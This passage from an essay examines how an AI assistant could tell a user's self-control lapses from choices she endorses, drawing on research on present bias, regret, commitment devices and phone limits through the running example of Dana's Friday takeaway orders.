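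Members who foresaw their own reluctance might instead have chosen a flat fee to encourage themselves, since it makes each extra visit free. But monthly members also let more than two full months pass between their last visit and cancelling, and paid $187 on average for that unused time. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that a sophisticated person would cancel within about two weeks even with a β of 0.5, while a naive person with a β of 0.7 would take over 60 days, roughly as long as members took.

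Over-optimism is probably only part of the explanation. The researchers also asked the 48 people in the mall to imagine that they expected to go five times a month, and 18 of them still preferred a $70 monthly contract to a ten-visit pass.

Most members probably did mean to go to the gym, or they would have had little reason to pay so much, but the visits they missed were not necessarily lapses. DellaVigna and Malmendier's data fit both people who overestimated their self-control and people who overestimated how efficiently they would get things done. Someone who expected three free evenings a week but had only one made a bad forecast, and she might never have resolved to go so often if she had known.

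An assistant that saw only the payments would make a different mistake: it would overestimate how often the members went. DellaVigna and Malmendier point out that anyone who assumed these members had accurate expectations when they chose their contracts would have concluded that they went at least twice a week. When a membership renews automatically, another month's fee also isn't evidence of a new resolution.

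### Written instructions and past choices

An assistant may have both a user's record and the user's instructions. Ellis and Huang compared the two in an online experiment with 267 American adults in early 2026. Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times, wrote instructions for an AI to choose for them, and then made 13 more choices between similar lotteries. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received the first 13 choices and another received the instructions. Part of each person's pay could depend on the AI's choices, which gave them a reason to write carefully.

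The copy given past choices correctly predicted 74% of the later ones, the copy given instructions predicted 71%, and the model with no information about the person predicted 65%. Two past choices predicted as well as the instructions, provided they weren't ones that almost everyone answers the same way.

The instructions fell short largely because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote the instructions instead, based on the person's first 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%. This method wouldn't help an assistant find lapses, because instructions drafted from Dana's orders would include any lapses in those orders.

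Past choices had a larger advantage over instructions for people with more behavioural biases of a kind named after the economist Maurice Allais. For example, someone might take a certain prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Both chances are a quarter of what they were, so under the standard theory of rational choice her preference should not change. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four reversals of this general kind in each person. Each reversal was associated with a fall in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the copy with instructions and 2.6 points for the copy with past choices. The two copies did not differ significantly in accuracy for people with no reversals.

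Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more reversals have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. But perhaps these people wrote down a simple rule that they believed in, and then kept departing from it. In either case, past choices would predict later choices better than the instructions would, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

The way the experiment measures accuracy is also a problem, as it was for the forecasts of Dana's Fridays. It compares each source with what the same person chose later, so it shows which source better predicts people's choices but can't show which better captures the choices they endorse. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear where present bias makes them choose differently from what they say, and they leave such cases to later research.

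Dana may not be able to say which source the assistant should use. When one copy of Claude predicted better than the other, 56% of people chose to delegate to the better one, which is not significantly different from guessing. Dana's resolution could also count for more with one assistant than with another simply because they use different AI models. When the AI had both sources and they led to different predictions, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

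### Which resolutions to trust

A resolution is better evidence if it is specific. "I'll make the lentils on Friday, even if I get home late" leaves little doubt about what would break it, or about which excuse Dana has already ruled out. Specific plans also help people follow through. Sheeran and Webb cite a review of 94 studies in which people who made if-then plans, such as "If I get home after six, then I'll make the noodles", did 0.65 standard deviations better than people who had only an intention.

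A resolution is also stronger evidence when the user repeats it. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, intentions correlated with later behaviour at 0.60 among people with stable intentions and at 0.27 among people with less stable ones. Jekauc and colleagues suggest asking people every day from Monday to Friday whether they intend to go to Friday's fitness class. Dana would soon tire of that, but the assistant could ask her on Sunday and again on Thursday. A plan that the app copies from week to week doesn't count as repetition. Even a stable resolution may not be her own, since people can repeat a parent's opinion for decades.

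A resolution is also better evidence if the user makes it in private, where she has less reason to perform. Sheeran and Webb report that when other people notice an intention that supports a person's idea of who they are, the person is less likely to act on it, because they feel they have already become that sort of person. A message to the assistant is more private than a shared calendar, although some users may want to impress it.

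Recent resolutions are less likely to be out of date, but the latest statement isn't always the best evidence. What Dana says on the sofa at seven on Friday is current, but she says it when the temptation is strongest, so Thursday evening is probably a better time to ask.

Finally, a resolution is better evidence if she makes it with her past failures in mind. Unless a penalty backs it, a resolution is easy to state, so people can resolve to do things they have never managed. Conner and Norman report that intentions better predict changes in behaviour when they are realistic. But people often avoid the information that would make their intentions realistic, which Sheeran and Webb call "The Ostrich Problem". For example, few regularly check their bank balance or keep track of what they eat.

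On Sunday, Dana's assistant could mention that she has cooked on eight of the last 26 Fridays and ask whether she still wants to plan on cooking this Friday. If she laughs and says to put down takeaway, cooking was probably only a wish. If she says yes and asks for the ingredients for something quick because she is always exhausted by Friday, she has made her resolution knowing what usually goes wrong. If she then orders a curry that Friday because she is tired, the assistant has much better grounds for suspecting a lapse.

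## Regret as evidence

By Saturday morning Dana may wish she had cooked. That regret would give the assistant her own judgment of Friday's curry, and it would count as evidence even if she had made no resolution. But people use "regret" for several different feelings, and how much they regret a choice depends on when someone asks.

Psychologists usually treat regret as a comparison in which a person thinks that things would be better now if she had chosen differently, and blames herself. People rarely say they regret bad luck. *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (Gilovich and Medvec, 1994) reports 213 regrets collected from 77 people, of which only ten concerned events outside the person's control, such as having had polio as a child.

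### Outcomes, decisions and guilt

Suppose a friend offers Dana a coin toss that pays her £30 for heads and costs her £10 for tails. She can easily afford to lose, so she accepts, and the coin lands tails. She may wish she had refused, but she would rightly take the same bet tomorrow. Now suppose she has promised herself to stop gambling, but she bets the rent on a horse at twenty to one and wins. She is delighted with the money but may still think she should never have placed the bet.

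Dana regrets the outcome of the coin toss and her decision to bet on the horse. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses psychologists' terms for these, calling the first "outcome regret" and the second "process regret". Guilt over breaking a norm is different from both. If Dana grew up hearing that takeaways are for lazy people, she can feel guilty about ordering a curry while believing it was a sensible choice.

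Only regret about the decision itself bears directly on whether a choice was a lapse. An assistant that looked for unhappy results would mistake the coin toss for a lapse and overlook the lapse in the horse example. But people can also regret a decision because it was an ordinary mistake. Dana might blame herself for ordering without checking the freezer and finding the lasagne there, even though she wasn't giving in to temptation.

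The strength of a regret isn't enough to distinguish a lapse from an endorsed choice. Towers, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, asked 500 New Zealanders about the greatest regret of their lives. In 57% of cases, the decision had gone against the person's own rules for living, and these regrets were the most intense. This mildly supports treating strong regret as a sign of a lapse, since breaking one's own rule is close to what a lapse is. But people can also feel terrible about breaking a rule they never agreed with.

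### From regret to lapse

The argument that Dana's regret reveals a lapse goes roughly like this:

1. On Saturday, Dana regrets her decision to order the curry.
2. So on Saturday she judges that cooking would have been better.
3. She already judged this on Friday evening, or had resolved to act on it.
4. Therefore, the order was a lapse.

The second premise is usually true if the feeling is regret over the decision and not guilt. The third is much weaker. Dana may have sincerely thought on Friday that takeaway was the better choice, then changed her mind overnight or after looking at her bank balance. In that case, the order wasn't a lapse unless she had resolved to cook.

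Dana is also not a neutral judge on Saturday, because she has already had her restful evening and now has to do without the leftovers and the money she would have saved. Suppose she has no present bias, and cooking would take 7 units of effort on Friday and give her 6 units of benefit on Saturday. Ordering is better by 1 unit, and she would have said so the Sunday before. But if on Saturday she counts only what still affects her, she is 6 units worse off for having ordered, and she wishes she had cooked. She would wish the same if cooking had taken 70 units of effort. This kind of regret can follow any choice that gives up a later benefit for ease now, including sensible ones.

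People don't have to count this way, but past burdens do seem to shrink. Gilovich and Medvec describe an experiment in which Cornell students and alumni estimated how much an extra, demanding course would harm their grades, sleep and social lives. Students thinking about the current semester expected the most disruption. Those thinking about the previous semester expected less, and alumni who had left about three and a half years earlier expected the least. Dana may likewise remember on Saturday that she was tired but underrate how hard cooking would have been. (Whether a later self should have any authority over an earlier one is a separate question.)

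### Regret over months and years

Regret also changes long after the event. Gilovich and Medvec asked 32 adults in public places in Ithaca, New York, to recall the action and the failure to act that they most regretted, both from the past week and from their whole life. For the past week, 53% regretted the action more, but for their whole life only 16% did, and the other 84% regretted the failure to act more.

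Later researchers have found a much smaller shift. Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, analysed 2,600 answers from visitors to a Chicago museum. Among those asked about the last few days, 58% regretted something they had done more than something they had not done, compared with 51% of those asked about their whole life. Richardson and Gilovich suspect that many visitors were young and had not had long to miss out on things. They report that Yeung and Feldman, in an earlier replication, found the pattern in three of the designs they tried but not in the one used at the museum.

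This pattern is hard to apply to Dana because she both ordered a curry and failed to cook. If it holds, her regret about ordering should fade and her regret about not cooking should last, although both concern the same evening. The assistant could get different answers just by wording the question differently.

Keinan and Kivetz, in *Repenting Hyperopia*, studied choices between work and pleasure, which are closer to what an assistant deals with. "Hyperopia", literally long-sightedness, here means too much self-control. They asked 63 people in an airport and a city park to recall a time, either the previous week or at least five years earlier, when they had to choose between the two. Some recalled choosing work and others pleasure. Participants rated their present feelings from 1 to 7.

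| | Last week | At least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose work** | Regret 2.0, missing out 2.9 | Regret 3.4, missing out 4.3 |
| **Chose pleasure** | Regret 2.2, guilt 3.4 | Regret 1.4, guilt 1.7 |

Keinan and Kivetz argue that guilt about indulgence fades, while the feeling of having missed out persists or grows. They may be right, but they are comparing different people recalling different decisions. Someone who still remembers choosing work over pleasure five years ago probably missed a major event, such as a wedding, rather than an ordinary weeknight drink.

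Their study of winter breaks has less of this problem, because students have a winter break every year. They asked 69 students about either last week's break or last year's. Those looking back one week mostly wished they had studied, worked or saved more, while those looking back a year mostly wished they had travelled, spent or enjoyed themselves more.

In another study, 119 railway travellers imagined the same choice, between a rich chocolate cake and a healthy fruit salad, and said which option they would regret more. When they pictured looking back the next day, 27% said the salad. When they pictured looking back after five years, 78% did. So an assistant that used regret to identify lapses would classify either the cake or the salad as a lapse, depending on which delay it asked about.

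The five-year answer may be right about one dessert, because a single slice of cake won't affect anyone's health by then, but the same reasoning would excuse every slice. Dana would probably not regret any one curry in five years, though she might well regret eating one every Friday. Keinan and Kivetz make the same point about self-control, arguing that sensible choices can add up to a life without enough fun. They also accept that long-time smokers and compulsive buyers are likely to regret their indulgence.

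How far ahead people imagine their regret can affect what they choose as well as how they judge it. Keinan and Kivetz offered 122 students a lottery for either a $30 drugstore voucher or a subscription to a nightlife magazine. Of those who first considered what they would regret in ten years, 68% chose the magazine, compared with 34% of those who considered the next day and 40% of those who answered no question about regret. Keinan and Kivetz's *Remedying Hyperopia* reports field experiments in which shoppers who anticipated long-term regret bought more pleasurable things and spent more. A delivery company's assistant would therefore have a commercial reason to ask Dana what she will regret in ten years rather than what she will regret tomorrow.

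### Regretted phone sessions

Most of the detailed evidence on everyday regret comes from phone use, because researchers can ask about a session soon after it ends. *Reflect, not Regret* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2021) followed 29 young Android users in South Korea for a week. After a sample of sessions on four apps, a prompt showed users which features they had just used, such as messages or suggested posts, and asked them to tick any they regretted using. The prompt disappeared after five minutes. Users ticked at least one feature in 1,079 of the 4,069 sessions they answered about, or 26.5%.

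In 648 of those 1,079 sessions, they regretted only some of what they did. Someone might open Instagram to answer a friend and then drift into suggested posts. An assistant with a record of only "Instagram, 20 minutes" would have to classify either the whole session as a lapse or none of it.

Guo and colleagues waited until the evening to ask people about regret, reasoning that they need time to reflect. At 8 p.m. each day for a week, 17 Android users in the United States looked through screenshots of their sessions and rated their agreement with "I feel regret about this phone use session". They had also given their reason for opening each app when they opened it. They regretted sessions without a specific goal the most. One participant said they were less likely to regret using Facebook when they were giving themselves a nice break than when they were putting off a task.

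Both sets of ratings capture more than regret over decisions. Guo and colleagues deliberately left "regret" undefined, and one of their participants regretted reading political news when the comments were obnoxious, which sounds like regret over an outcome. Some of Cho and colleagues' participants regretted using their phone while eating with others because it broke a social norm, which is closer to guilt.

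*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people regret long social media sessions or ones that run longer than they intended. Over a week, 21 people reported on 1,445 sessions, afterwards rating their regret from 1 to 7 and saying whether they had spent more or less time than intended. Regret correlated at 0.48 with overrunning the intended time and only 0.20 with the session's length. This fits the idea that people regret departing from their own plans. But participants reported their intentions at the same time as their regret, so feeling bad may have led some of them to remember a stricter intention. Recording their plans before each session would be a better test.

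In interviews, some participants said they had known while scrolling that they were avoiding a task and had felt regret from the start. Regret felt while scrolling is much better evidence of akrasia than later regret, because it shows what the person thought at the time.

Assistants can't yet reliably predict regret from passive data. Ahmed and colleagues trained a model to predict, before a session began, whether the user would regret it more than usual, based on signals such as the hour and recent screen time. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.54 for people it had no data on. Even after it had learned from each person's earlier sessions, it reached the researchers' threshold for acceptable performance, 0.70, for only five of the 21 people.

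### Refunds, cancellations and deleted apps

An assistant could also look for things people do when they regret a choice, such as returning a purchase, cancelling a subscription, deleting an app or clearing their viewing history. These actions leave a date in the record and take some effort, so they are less likely than a survey answer to be careless. But people often do them for other reasons. They may return a jacket because it doesn't fit, cancel a streaming service because they have finished a series, delete an app to free up storage, or clear their viewing history to hide a birthday present.

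Uninstalling an app can be either a lapse or an endorsed choice. Ahmed and colleagues found that people uninstall the apps meant to limit their scrolling. Some may have been giving in to temptation, but others had a fair complaint, such as having to unblock YouTube whenever they needed it.

These traces are more useful when they show how soon a user reversed a choice and which choices she tends to reverse. If she returns a coat unopened the next morning, she can't have been disappointed by wearing it, though she may have found it cheaper elsewhere. If she regularly returns things she bought after midnight but keeps what she bought at lunchtime, poor fit is an unlikely explanation.

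Deleting an account is a more dramatic trace of regret. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that the people who announce they are leaving a platform are often its heaviest users. They offer this as an everyday observation, not a measurement, but it fits their model, in which people can use a platform more and more and then suddenly quit.

A lack of visible regret in the record is very weak evidence that the user endorsed a choice. Someone who regrets a curry can't return it after eating it, and people can be slow to cancel, as the gym members were.

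### When regret is missing

A person may also feel no regret after a lapse. Regret requires a comparison, so it can disappear when someone stops thinking about the alternative. After months of takeaways, Dana may no longer compare Friday's curry with the dinner she could have cooked. An assistant might notice that she complained about the early orders and not the later ones, but a real change of mind would leave the same pattern.

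Excuses can remove regret as well. Someone who rationalises a lapse on Friday may still believe the excuse on Saturday. Gilovich and Medvec argue that people do more to ease regret over actions than over failures to act, partly by finding silver linings. Towers and colleagues found that people regretted a decision less when they thought it had been justified at the time. But the decisions were made nearly 22 years earlier on average, so people may have come up with some of those justifications later.

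Of the 677 people who returned Towers and colleagues' questionnaire, 126 said they had no regrets in life. An assistant shouldn't conclude that these people never lapse.

### How to ask about Friday

Regret is more informative if Dana anticipates it. If she says on Sunday that she would be annoyed with herself for ordering, she held that standard before she ordered the curry, so Saturday's leftovers can't have created it. In asking about future regret, the assistant should specify a time. When Keinan and Kivetz asked travellers about future regret without specifying one, only 24% chose the salad, almost the same share as when they asked about regret the next day. People seem to answer for the near future unless told otherwise.

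The regret should also last. The assistant could ask on Saturday and again three weeks later, when the money and the missing leftovers matter less. Ahmed and colleagues found almost no relation between regret and how long people took to answer, but they kept only answers given within an hour, which is far too short to show that regret lasts. The later question should cover all the month's Fridays together, because a single curry is easy to forgive.

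Finally, the regret should not depend on how things turned out. If the curry arrived cold, the assistant can ask Dana whether she would still regret not cooking if it had been perfect. Better still, it can ask after a Friday when the food was excellent. It should also ask about the Fridays when she cooked. If she regrets those just as often, her regret is weak evidence that ordering takeaway is a lapse, because she may just be hard on herself at weekends.

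## Commitment devices as evidence

Dana regrets Friday's curry afterwards, but she can also act beforehand to try to prevent it. She might delete the delivery app on Thursday night, or promise a friend £20 if she orders. Economists call these commitment devices, meaning restrictions or penalties that people place on their own future choices. They look like better evidence than a resolution because they make ordering harder or more expensive. If Dana only says that she will cook, she can still order without a penalty, whereas after promising the £20 she has to pay it on top of the price of the meal.

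### Why anyone would want fewer options

Someone whose preferences stay the same gains nothing from having fewer options, because she can ignore the ones she doesn't want, but a person who foresees her own present bias may be glad to have some removed.

In the earlier example, where Dana's β is 0.7, cooking is worth 0.7 to her on Sunday but −0.8 on Friday, so she orders, which is worth zero. Now suppose that ordering also brings a penalty of *P* units the following week. On Friday she discounts the penalty just as she discounts the later benefit of cooking, so ordering is worth −0.7*P*. She cooks only if that is lower than −0.8, so the penalty has to exceed 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14. For other values of β, it has to exceed 5/β − 6, where 5 is the effort of cooking and 6 is the later benefit.

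With a penalty of 1.2, Dana cooks and never pays it, so on Sunday she values the arrangement at 0.7 and would accept a fee of up to that amount to have it. A penalty of 1 would be worse than none, because on Friday ordering would be worth −0.7 and cooking −0.8, so she would still order and would pay the penalty as well.

The table shows how four versions of Dana would see the penalty of 1.2 on Sunday.

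| | What she expects to do without the penalty | What she expects from the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias, and cooking brings 6 | Cook | Nothing, as she will never pay it |
| No present bias, and cooking brings 4.2 | Order | It would make her cook, and leave her 0.8 worse off |
| β of 0.7, and she knows it | Order | It would make her cook, as she wants to |
| β of 0.7, and she has no idea | Cook | Nothing, as she thinks she will never pay it |

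Only the third Dana has a reason to want the penalty, so a request for one looks like strong evidence. A refusal is much less informative, because the first Dana, who has no self-control problem, and the fourth, who doesn't know about hers, would both turn the penalty down.

### Temptation that she resists

A person may also want fewer options because resisting temptation is unpleasant. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, imagine someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning but craves a hamburger by noon. She might choose a vegetarian restaurant even if she could have held out against the hamburger. In their model, the value of a menu is

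max(*u* + *v*) − max(*v*)

where *u* is how good an option is when nothing tempts her, *v* is how tempting it is, and each maximum covers every option on the menu. She chooses the option with the highest *u* + *v*. If that isn't the most tempting one, the difference in *v* is what self-control costs her.

Suppose cooking has a *u* of 1 and a *v* of 0 for Dana, and takeaway has a *u* of 0 and a *v* of 0.6. If she can only cook, her evening is worth 1. If she can do either, she cooks, because 1 is more than 0.6, but the evening is worth only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If takeaway became more tempting, with a *v* of 1.5, she would order it and the evening would be worth 0.

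Even if Dana cooked every Friday, she could still have a good reason to delete the takeaway app, because doing so would spare her an hour of wanting a curry. Her assistant would see a commitment device and no lapses, and might wrongly conclude that she doesn't need the device. Deleting the app is evidence that takeaway tempts her, but not that her past orders were lapses.

The two theories also differ on who benefits. In the present-bias model, Sunday's Dana gains from the penalty at the expense of Friday's Dana, who would rather order. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that her preferences don't change between the two days, so removing the temptation makes her better off. They also assume that only the most tempting option on a menu matters, though they concede that temptations might instead add up, which seems a real possibility for an app with 200 restaurants.

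### Savings accounts and cigarettes

In one of the first field tests of a commitment device, reported in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered 710 clients of a rural bank in the Philippines an account that they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so the main difference was the restriction. Even so, 202 people (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among the people offered the account than in a control group.

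Before making the offer, the researchers asked clients whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and then 200 pesos in six months or 300 in seven. Someone who would take the 200 in the first choice but wait for the 300 in the second shows the reversal that present bias predicts. Women who answered this way were significantly more likely to open the account, as the theory predicts.

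The link wasn't statistically significant for men, though. Ashraf and colleagues also asked the same questions about rice and about ice cream, which they had considered an ideal temptation, but those answers didn't predict who opened an account. Perhaps people are present-biased about some things and not others, in which case a locked savings account is poor evidence about Dana's dinners.

Many people also opened an account but didn't go on to save. John (2018) points out in *When Commitment Fails* that half of these clients made no deposit after the first. Only six of the 62 who had chosen a target sum reached it within a year.

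John also describes an experiment by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, who offered Filipino smokers an account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. The offer raised the chance of quitting by three percentage points. Only 11% of smokers accepted it, and 66% of those who did failed the test, losing 277 pesos on average. Some of the 89% who declined may have wanted to quit but expected to lose their money, so declining the offer doesn't show that they were happy to smoke.

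### Gym members who took both contracts

Studies like these treat accepting a commitment device as a sign that the person wants to control her later behaviour. Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested this assumption in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019) with 1,248 members of a university-affiliated gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym on at least 12 days in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so its only attraction is the pressure to exercise. Nearly half (49%) chose it.

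The researchers then offered the opposite contract, a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only for going on 11 days or fewer. Few gym members want help exercising less, but 31% took this contract too. In the first two of the study's three rounds, members also saw pairs of contracts with thresholds of eight and 16 days.

| Threshold | Took the contract to go more | Took the contract to go less | Took both, among those who took the contract to go more |
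|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 days | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 days | 32% | 27% | 43% |

People who took a contract to go more were more likely than others to take one to go less. At the 12-day threshold, 43% of them did, compared with about 19% of everyone else. If people had known what they wanted, those who took the first contract should have been especially unlikely to take the second.

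Careless reading doesn't seem to explain this. The instructions underlined the difference between the contracts, and excluding people who failed attention or comprehension checks lowered the 31% only to 30%. Even among people who took both contracts, those expecting frequent attendance gave themselves a higher chance of meeting the first target and a lower chance of meeting the second.

Carrera and colleagues think that many people understood the contracts but misjudged their value, which economists call noisy valuation. Errors of this kind don't cancel out when the answer is yes or no. Suppose only 5% of people really want a contract, and everyone has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer. Of every 1,000 people, 45 of the 50 who want it say yes, and so do 95 of the 950 who don't. Take-up is then 14%, and about two-thirds of those who accepted did so by mistake. Social pressure would have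 a similar effect, because some people like to say yes, or assume that a university wouldn't offer them something useless.

Choosing a contract also revealed little about a member's present bias. The researchers estimated an average β of 0.55 from people's forecasts, their visits and the value they put on various rewards. Members believed theirs was 0.84. Among those who took the 12-day contract, the figures were similar, at 0.50 and 0.81. The people who most overestimated their future attendance were slightly more likely to commit to going often. When the researchers assigned the 12-day contract at random, it added 3.5 visits among people who had wanted it and 4.0 among people who hadn't.

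### When self-knowledge lowers demand

The experiment also tested what happens when people learn about their own self-control problem. Half of the participants saw a graph of their visits over the previous 20 weeks, which made no difference on its own. In the later rounds, the researchers also asked people to estimate their average from the graph, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This version lowered people's forecasts and reduced the β they believed they had from 0.86 to 0.78, while the estimate of their actual β stayed at 0.54.

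Take-up of the contracts to exercise more fell by about eight percentage points, although on the simple theory people who have just discovered a self-control problem should want more help with it.

The likely reason is that life is uncertain. Suppose Dana works late on some Fridays, when cooking would take 12 units of effort and ordering is the right choice. With the smallest penalty that works, about 1.14, she gains 1 unit on each ordinary Friday by cooking but loses 1.14 on each late one. The penalty is worth having as long as she works late on fewer than about 47% of Fridays. If her β is 0.5 and she knows it, she needs a penalty of 4 to make her cook, which is worth having only if she works late on fewer than 20% of Fridays. The worse her present bias, the larger the penalty she needs and the more she loses on each late Friday.

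Carrera and colleagues prove a more general version of this. When there is at least a moderate chance that the effort will exceed the benefit, people who see their own present bias clearly should usually refuse penalties, and those with the strongest bias have the most to lose from them. Of the members who took a contract to go more often, 35% missed the target. They estimate that taking the 12-day contract left people $18.69 worse off on average, judged by those people's own long-run preferences.

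So if Dana turns down a penalty, she may have no self-control problem, be unaware of the one she has, or be aware of it but also know what her Fridays are like. The results come from one gym and an $80 stake that the researchers supplied, and people might choose more carefully with larger sums. But they would probably be no less confused by an app that offers them a "focus pledge".

### Penalties that are too small

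People who know only part of the truth about themselves face a different danger, which is that they may choose a penalty too small to stop them and end up paying it. Suppose Dana's β is 0.7, but she believes it will be 0.8. She correctly expects that without a penalty she will order on Friday, since she thinks cooking will then be worth 0.8 × 6 − 5 = −0.2. She calculates that any penalty above 0.25 will be enough, so she picks 0.3. When Friday comes, ordering is worth −0.21 and cooking −0.8, so she orders the curry and pays the penalty. If she had known less about herself and believed her β was 0.9, she would have expected to cook and wouldn't have set a penalty.

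John found what looks like this mistake among 913 people in low-income areas of Mindanao, in the southern Philippines. Everyone received a personal savings plan and a free account with 100 pesos in it. Half could also open an account that committed them to regular deposits. If they defaulted, they paid a penalty to charity, which they had chosen the size of themselves. A quarter could open an account with restricted withdrawals, like the one in the earlier study, and the rest formed a control group.

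Of the people offered the account with regular deposits, 27% took it. The offer added an average of 429 pesos (about $10) to people's bank savings, compared with 148 pesos for the other account. But 55% of the clients who opened the regular-deposit account defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. Most clients either stopped as soon as they had opened the account or completed the whole plan. This is evidence against bad luck as the main cause of the defaults, because illnesses and lost jobs would have stopped people at all stages.

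John argues that the penalties were too weak, and tested this by measuring both present bias and people's awareness of it. Present bias alone predicted who defaulted but not who signed up. Among equally biased people, those more aware of their bias were less likely to open an account, and those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less. This fits the theory well, though persuasive marketing or over-optimism about income could also have led people to sign up for plans they couldn't keep.

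A broken commitment is ambiguous. Say Dana promises to pay her friend £2 whenever she orders takeaway, and then orders anyway. She may have chosen such a small penalty because she never cared much about cooking, or because she did care but underestimated how much she would want to stay on the sofa. Her assistant can't tell which from the broken promise alone.

### Limits on phones

Phone limits are the commitment device that an assistant is most likely to find in a behavioural record. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, some of whom were given an app that let them set daily limits on their other apps. Changes to the limits took effect only the next day. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% of those with the app set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks of the study. People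 who could set limits spent 22 minutes (16%) less a day on social media, browsers and YouTube than a control group. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

People's use of the limits is better evidence than a single agreement to an unfamiliar contract. They lived with their limits for 12 weeks and could change them, so confusion and curiosity should have worn off. Using the limits also correlated with other signs of a self-control problem, such as wanting to cut down, while taking up the gym contracts did not.

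The 78% is partly due to how the researchers presented the limits. Their surveys guided people through setting limits to match the screen time they had called ideal, and Allcott and colleagues suspect that the feature alone would have had less effect. Beforehand, only 23% of participants had said they were moderately or very interested in limits, and 42% had said they already used their phones the right amount. So at least a fifth of people probably kept limits on use they had described as fine. They may have found temptation tiresome even when they resisted it, or just gone along with the survey.

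Outside the experiment, few people use their phones' built-in limits. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, attributes this partly to settings menus that hide them. The absence of limits on a phone is therefore very weak evidence that its owner is content with how she uses it.

Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing mostly let people override a limit at once, so an override can itself be a lapse. But when a limit can't be overridden, people drop the tool altogether if they really need the blocked app. In the experiment, some participants could extend a limit immediately, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend it at all. The apps One Sec, ScreenZen and Unpluq add a similar delay before opening the app a user has tapped. Allcott and colleagues reason that if the temptation fades during the wait, the person's choice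 at the end will be closer to what they prefer.

### Asking for a price instead of a yes

Carrera and colleagues recommend a measure that doesn't depend on a yes-or-no answer. They ask someone what a reward for the behaviour is worth to her, and compare that with how she expects to behave.

Suppose Dana's assistant offers her £2 for each of the next four Fridays on which she cooks. She expects to cook on one of them without the reward and on three with it, so she expects to earn £6. If she had no present bias, the offer would be worth less than £6 to her, because she would be cooking two dinners she would otherwise prefer to skip. The trouble of cooking them would offset about half of the £4 she earns from them, so the offer would be worth about £4. If Dana would turn down £7 in cash to have the offer, the other £3 is what she would pay to get herself to cook two more dinners, or £1.50 for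 each.

The gym members answered questions like this about rewards of between $1 and $12 a visit. At $1 a visit, they expected to go about 13 times but valued the offer at $18.30. Some of the difference may have been a general liking for incentives, so the researchers' more cautious estimate leaves out the first dollar. It implies that members would pay $1.78 for each extra visit they could get their future selves to make. The information about overestimating attendance raised members' willingness to pay for a change in their behaviour, as the theory predicts, but lowered their take-up of contracts. The rise in willingness to pay also helps with the problem of unforeseen effort. If members had missed visits only because they were busier than they expected, learning about their overestimates would not have made them more willing to pay for pressure to go.

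The method works because people can err in both directions, so their mistakes roughly cancel out when averaged over hundreds of people. Dana's assistant can't do this with only one person. In the gym study, a third of the individual estimates were negative, as if the person would pay to exercise less, and Carrera and colleagues attribute most of these to error. The assistant could ask Dana about different rewards over several months, but by then she might remember her earlier answers or be tired of the subject.

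Forecasts are easier to collect than choices about commitment devices. The gym members predicted that they would make 11.5 visits over four weeks with no reward, but they made 7.2. If Dana says every Sunday that she expects to cook and usually doesn't, she is probably too naive about her own behaviour to ask for a commitment device, and the assistant shouldn't treat the lack of one as evidence against her resolution to cook.

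### Dana deletes the app

Commitments that Dana comes up with on her own avoid one weakness of the experiments, because nobody has pressed her to agree to them. Their meaning depends on the pattern. If she deletes the delivery app once, she may be short of storage or have read an article about willpower. If she deletes it every Thursday night and reinstalls it every Saturday, her reason probably has something to do with Fridays.

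What a commitment costs the user also matters. In the penalty experiments that Carrera and colleagues reviewed, take-up averaged 47% when researchers supplied the money at stake and 22% when people risked their own. A user who puts up her own £20 has probably thought harder about the commitment than one who accepts a free pledge.

If the assistant suggests the commitment, it could also offer the opposite one, as was done with the gym members. For example, it could offer to block takeaway orders on Fridays and also offer to block grocery orders. A user who accepts both is being agreeable or isn't paying attention. Accepting only the takeaway block wouldn't prove much, though, because the gym members who took only the contract to go more were no more willing than others to pay for a change in their behaviour.

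Suppose Dana does set a block, with a 20-minute delay before she can lift it. If she waits out the delay on an evening when her sister is visiting and then orders noodles for two, that order looks much more like an endorsed exception than one she places within a minute of sitting down. But the delay works best on urges that pass, such as the urge to check Instagram, and on an ordinary Friday she will usually be hungrier by the time it ends.

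## Second-order desires and endorsement on reflection

Dana blocks takeaway orders for Friday because she expects to want a curry and doesn't want that desire to decide what she has for dinner. Harry Frankfurt thought that people are separated from other animals by their ability to have desires about their own desires. If these second-order desires also show which choices are a person's own, the assistant could recognise a lapse by finding out which of her desires Dana wants to act on.

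### Wanting to want

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Dana's craving for curry is first-order, and her wish that she looked forward to cooking is second-order.

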